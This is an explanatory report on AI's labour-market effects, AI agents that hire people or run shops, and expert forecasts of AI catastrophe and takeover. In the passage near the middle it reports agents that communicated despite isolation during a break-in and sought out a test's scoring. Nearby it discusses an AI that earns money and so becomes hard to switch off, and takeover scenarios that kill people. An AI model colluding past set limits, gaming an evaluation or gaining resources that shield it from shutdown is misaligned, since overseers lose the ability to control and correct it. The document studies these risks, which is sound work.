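- Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers since late 2022. They found some evidence that exposed occupations were hiring fewer young people, but it was barely significant.

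All three could be right. A company that stops hiring beginners does not dismiss anyone, so its existing workers keep their pay and hours. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't appear in the statistics as an unemployed programmer. But interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so AI may not be the main reason for the fall in employment among the young.

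All three studies also cover a period before most of the change Anthropic reports in its own research. They are good evidence that the AI of 2023 to 2025 displaced few workers, but weak evidence about the AI of late 2026.

The share of American income that goes to workers has reached a record low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). If that continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (The share of about 60 percent that other economists use is higher mainly because national income leaves out the wear and tear of equipment.)

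AI can't fully explain the fall in labour's share of income, because the share peaked around 1970 and had fallen a long way before chatbots came into use. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean falling wages. Data centres may lower the share because their chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and replacing them adds to gross income without making anyone richer.

### AI agents that hire people

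RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. By 3 December, it was advertising more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. Its home page did not show how many tasks had been completed or how much workers had earned in total.

The best available figures suggest that very few people found work there in its first weeks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 listings public on 20 February. These had places for 12,049 workers, because a single listing might offer 500 places for people to follow a social media account. Workers had filled at most 295 of the places, or about 2.5 percent, and one of the paper's tables implies that they had filled only about a hundred. There were at least a hundred applications for every place filled.

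The people posting tasks had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no places filled. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. For one listing, a researcher followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

Most of the customers were probably people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, of which 531 had already been cancelled. After removing advertisements and other listings that asked for no work, 779 remained. The websites labelled 676 of these as coming from humans and 72 as coming from agents or bots, and those 72 were posted under 20 names. Two competing websites were nearly empty by August, with no open tasks on one and four on the other.

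The labels are unreliable because a person can post through a channel meant for software and an AI can operate an ordinary web browser. Mehta and Deshkumar traced about a third of their listings to software channels, though the website's records labelled almost all of these as human. One account named "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier. An agent called "Clawdia" asked for someone in Barcelona to hand over an item at an exact time. Another wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

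Three quarters of the listings with an agent label were for physical tasks, compared with 45 percent of those with a human label. This roughly fits comparative advantage, since an agent has little reason to pay someone to type. But the agent listings came from only 20 names, so a few unusual customers could account for the difference.

The person or company behind each listing provides the money, and RentAHuman holds it until whoever posted the task approves the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent usually works for a company or a developer, so a worker who wasn't paid would have someone to pursue if she could identify them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists as an open question who would be liable if an agent asked for something illegal. This question already matters in practice, because some of the listings that Mehta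 and Deshkumar found asked people to open accounts in bulk, and one asked for someone to attend job interviews under another person's name.

### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, gives AI agents real businesses to run and observes the results. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed job applicants by phone. By September 2026, $60,000 was left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

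Luna picked two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay. In August, Luna dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna recommended dismissal after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One of the founders said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

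A clerk at the shop described his manager, Luna, as "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave customers alone. Luna has also asked him several times to tidy away a loose coaster that is actually an electrical cover fixed in place. He still calls it a decent manager and says it is flexible about time off.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done worse. Its manager, an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, started in March with 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000. In June it had 18,486 kronor left, a loss of 94 percent in under three months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*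 (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

Andon Labs reported in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. These results may not last. An agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices also lost money at first. According to The Next Web, most of the loss-making weeks disappeared after Anthropic gave it a newer model and better tools, though the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors.

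The clerks in San Francisco resemble delegated workers in that an AI gives them tasks. But Luna is plainly not better than they are at running a shop, and Andon Labs would have to pay them even if Luna sold nothing. The shop therefore can't show whether people could live on what an AI earned. It also doesn't test the limit that cheap machines would put on wages, because Andon Labs has no machine that could do the clerks' work for less.

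### What AI still needs from people

People supply nearly everything that keeps an AI system running:

| Need | Who supplies it | What AI can already do towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories with thousands of skilled workers | Help to design them |
| Electricity | Power companies and builders | Help to plan and run the grid |
| Repairs | Technicians for machines, engineers for software | Fix a good deal of software |
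| Other physical work | Employees and people hired for single tasks | Advertise the job and choose the worker |
| Money | Investors and customers | Make sales, though not a profit in Andon Labs' shops |
| Legal standing | The company that owns the AI | Prepare the documents for a person to sign |

Shortages of things people make have already slowed AI's expansion. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging, with delays measured in years. The agency hardly changed its forecast for 2030 because of these shortages, despite the investment boom. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI's capacity for self-repair would currently be close to zero for hardware, though not for software.

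Human workers can also depend on AI systems. When two doctors visited Luna's shop in June, Luna was offline, and the clerk couldn't sell them anything because nobody had authorised him to take payments. They needed about two weeks of emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. The clerk could have sold them the mugs during their visit if Andon Labs had set up the shop to allow it.

An AI can depend on people and still disobey them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind the July break-in at Hugging Face had communicated with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

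The incident lends some support to premise 4, that humans could not stop a superior rival from taking what it wanted. It shows that agents can work together to get past the limits people set, without being told to attack anyone. But the agents still ran on computers that people owned and could switch off. No test of weaker systems can settle whether people could switch off an AI that outperformed them at nearly everything. Nothing in the record of 2026 bears on premise 1, which concerns why humans dominate other animals.

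The final step of the argument is that humans would lose their resources to a rival able to take them. This step cannot be observed because no such rival exists. Higher phone prices and fewer entry-level jobs would be consistent with the early stages of gradual disempowerment, but also with an ordinary investment boom, in which people lose some things and later gain others.

Money may be the need in the table most worth monitoring. An agent that reliably earned more than it cost to run could rent its own chips and pay people to do the repairs, if someone were willing to hold the bank account. Its suppliers would then have a reason to keep it running, which would make it much harder to switch off even if it had no robot body or chip factory.

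## What forecasters and researchers expect

Nobody can yet observe how people would fare against a superior rival, so several organisations have asked informed people how likely they think various bad outcomes are. Few of the questions mention competition for resources, but some are relevant to how many people would survive.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. The others were experts, including AI specialists.

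Participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Because nobody could check the forecasts until 2100, participants also guessed the others' answers, and the closest guesses earned rewards. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

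In the tournament, an AI "catastrophe" meant that AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates for 2100 in the second and third columns:

| Group | Catastrophe (%) | Extinction (%) | Catastrophes that leave at least 5,000 people (%) |
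|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13 | 0.38 | 82 |
| AI experts (30) | 12 | 3 | 75 |
| Superforecasters who best guessed others' answers (16) | 1.82 | 0.088 | 95 |
| AI experts who best guessed others' answers (5) | 3 | 0.24 | 92 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If experts give catastrophe a 12 percent chance and extinction a 3 percent chance, then about one catastrophe in four is also an extinction, and the rest leave survivors. This is a rough guide because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other.

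Superforecasters also gave nuclear catastrophe a 4 percent chance and nuclear extinction a 0.074 percent chance. By the same arithmetic, their forecasts imply about a 2 percent chance that a nuclear catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, compared with 18 percent for an AI catastrophe. They thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but that an AI catastrophe was almost ten times as likely to end in extinction.

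Humanity counts as surviving if at least 5,000 people remain. This covers a disaster that killed 11 percent of humanity and left more than 7 billion people, as well as one that left only 6,000. A smaller population would count as extinct even if thousands of people were still alive, just as mountain gorillas would be extinct by this standard although just over 1,000 remain.

Neither question covers a slow decline, either. If humanity shrank by 5 percent a year because people had fewer children, the decline would be about as fast as that of the American horse population. Humanity would take about 280 years to fall to 5,000, and nobody would have to die early, so this would not count as a catastrophe or an extinction by 2100. A future in which everyone lived comfortably under the control of machines would not count as either.

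The low estimates partly reflect doubts that very capable AI will arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the economy just as deeply. The 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and about 20 AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Under the same assumption, the two groups' median estimates of extinction by 2200 were 3 and 7 percent, respectively. Superforecasters thought extinction unlikely even when they granted something close to premise 2, so they must also have doubted a later step in the argument.

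### Would people in remote places survive?

One of their reasons was that killing everybody is very hard. A team in the tournament pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes, adding that "5000 is an incredibly small number of people". Another team argued that even an AI determined to collect resources would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village. A third compared remote villagers to raccoons, which people don't exterminate because raccoons pose little threat.

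This is a good argument about deliberate attack, since an AI that wanted to stop people from switching it off would have little reason to hunt down villagers who had never seen a computer. But competition does not require hunting. A painkiller given to cattle killed almost all of India's vultures, although nobody was hunting them.

Other participants in the tournament replied that an AI might cool the whole planet because computers run better in the cold, or remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting. Several AIs might also fight over resources and kill people as a by-product. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* responds to the forecasters by arguing that people who are no threat to an AI still have to live with the side effects of its industry, which could grow exponentially.

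Waste heat from an AI economy could warm the whole planet, including remote islands as well as cities. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. If an AI economy started at that level and doubled its use every year, it would use about 20,000 terawatts after ten years, roughly a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Unless the energy came from sunlight that was already warming the ground, the extra heat would raise the planet's temperature by 10 °C or more.

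The Sahara is also a poor refuge. Bardi expects AI to target deserts first because they suit solar panels, so those two million people might be among the first to lose their land. A tribe in a cloudy rainforest would be safer, as long as the climate stayed habitable.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that industrial expansion by an AI in full control would cause human extinction if the AI had no motive to keep people alive. He thinks a very weak motive might be enough for it to spare them, because doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. If he is right, the survival of people in remote places would depend more on the AI's motives than on their remoteness.

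In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die merely as bystanders, because they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If people fought for their land, competition would become war, and an AI that won could keep expanding into places that had stayed out of the fighting.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a study of whether an AI could deliberately exterminate humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he writes that this would be very hard, though not impossible, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. The AI would also have to keep itself running without human help. But he accepts that a sufficiently altered climate could leave people no niche anywhere. Vermeer says that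 none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is reassuring about deliberate attempts to kill people, but the study did not examine what would happen if industry grew beyond what the planet could support.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the institute puts questions to superforecasters and members of the public as well. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about progress:

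| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The rapid scenario roughly grants premise 2, so the last figure is the closest thing to a current expert estimate of what would follow from that premise. The median expert thinks a superior intelligence would probably not kill a tenth of humanity this century. People could still lose most of their land and all of their influence without such a death toll. In the same scenario, the median expert saw about a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest economies with democratic governments would become authoritarian by 2040. This is some support for Kulveit and colleagues, who expect governments to need their citizens less.

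The panel's experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. If AI displaced people gradually, there might be no such disaster to serve as a warning.

The usual benchmark for AI researchers' views is still a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which asked how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so the median does not represent a consensus.

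The wording also combines the mildest and worst grades of displacement. A respondent could answer 70 percent whether they expected machines to keep people as people keep horses or expected nobody to survive. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) separated the two outcomes using groups of comparable events, and found AI control of the world much more likely than human extinction. His result, like the count of extinct human species, depends on which cases one treats as comparable.

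Some specialists have become more alarmed since these surveys. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as saying that "most people could die," which leaves open the possibility that some would survive.

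### Do people find the argument convincing?

AI Impacts also tested the displacement argument on the American public. In an informal poll, it asked about 570 people how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated it from 1 to 5 and answered the first question again. The arguments included the second species argument and one about competition. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* explains that competition can reward whatever behaviour survives best, even if everyone dislikes the result.

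AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports that the second species argument ranked in the middle at raising people's estimates of AI risk, behind arguments about human conflict, dangerous tools and the speed of change. The competition argument was among the least effective. But every argument got an average rating between 2 and 3, including a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production, which people rated third most compelling of the eleven. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the poll can't reliably rank them, and it didn't test whether any of them is sound.

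Experts may not have considered the argument closely either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the usual name for the main reason to expect a machine to acquire resources. The rest might still have thought of the idea themselves.

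### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and short-term accuracy has so far not shown whose forecasts of it are right. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in a forecasting tournament on existential risk had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

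Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. This is a reason to distrust their doubts about premise 2, but a weaker reason to distrust their doubts about extinction, because they mostly kept those doubts when the institute asked them to assume very capable AI.

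Small changes in wording can affect estimates more than expertise does. When the tournament's organisers asked the public about extinction risk, a change of format moved the median answer from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. Wording affects researchers' answers too. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 661 other researchers only about extinction or disempowerment that resulted from people's inability to control AI. This leaves out some of the ways AI could cause those outcomes, so the answers should have been lower, but the median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* on the surveys that it keeps asking the same thing in several ways because the answers are so sensitive to framing.

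The panel has had trouble with wording too. One question asked members to predict how the panel would later judge events, rather than how probable the events were. The institute corrected its first report after readers complained, according to the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 took part, or about 14 percent. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in such a survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought the questions took the risk for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared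 with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. Selection could also lower the estimates of risk, because people who think AI will ruin the world may be less likely to build it for a living.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. They were asked the 2023 question, to which AI researchers had given 5 percent, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both before and after the talk, and their median rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent.

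The most serious problem for the displacement argument is that hardly anyone asks forecasters what causes they have in mind. An estimate of 5 percent may come from fear of a terrorist with an AI assistant, a war that machines start by mistake, or a slow loss of farmland.

Kauk did ask about causes, but he asked 241 language models, whose answers probably echo what people have written. Loss of control over "rogue" AI was the most likely cause in 88 percent of the answers, and an "AI race", which included evolutionary pressures that might displace humanity, in 10 percent. These categories divide the argument for displacement oddly, because the same loss could fall under either. An AI that took farmers' wheat fields would count as "rogue" if it did so because it sought power, but as part of the "race" if it did so because its lineage had outgrown all the others.
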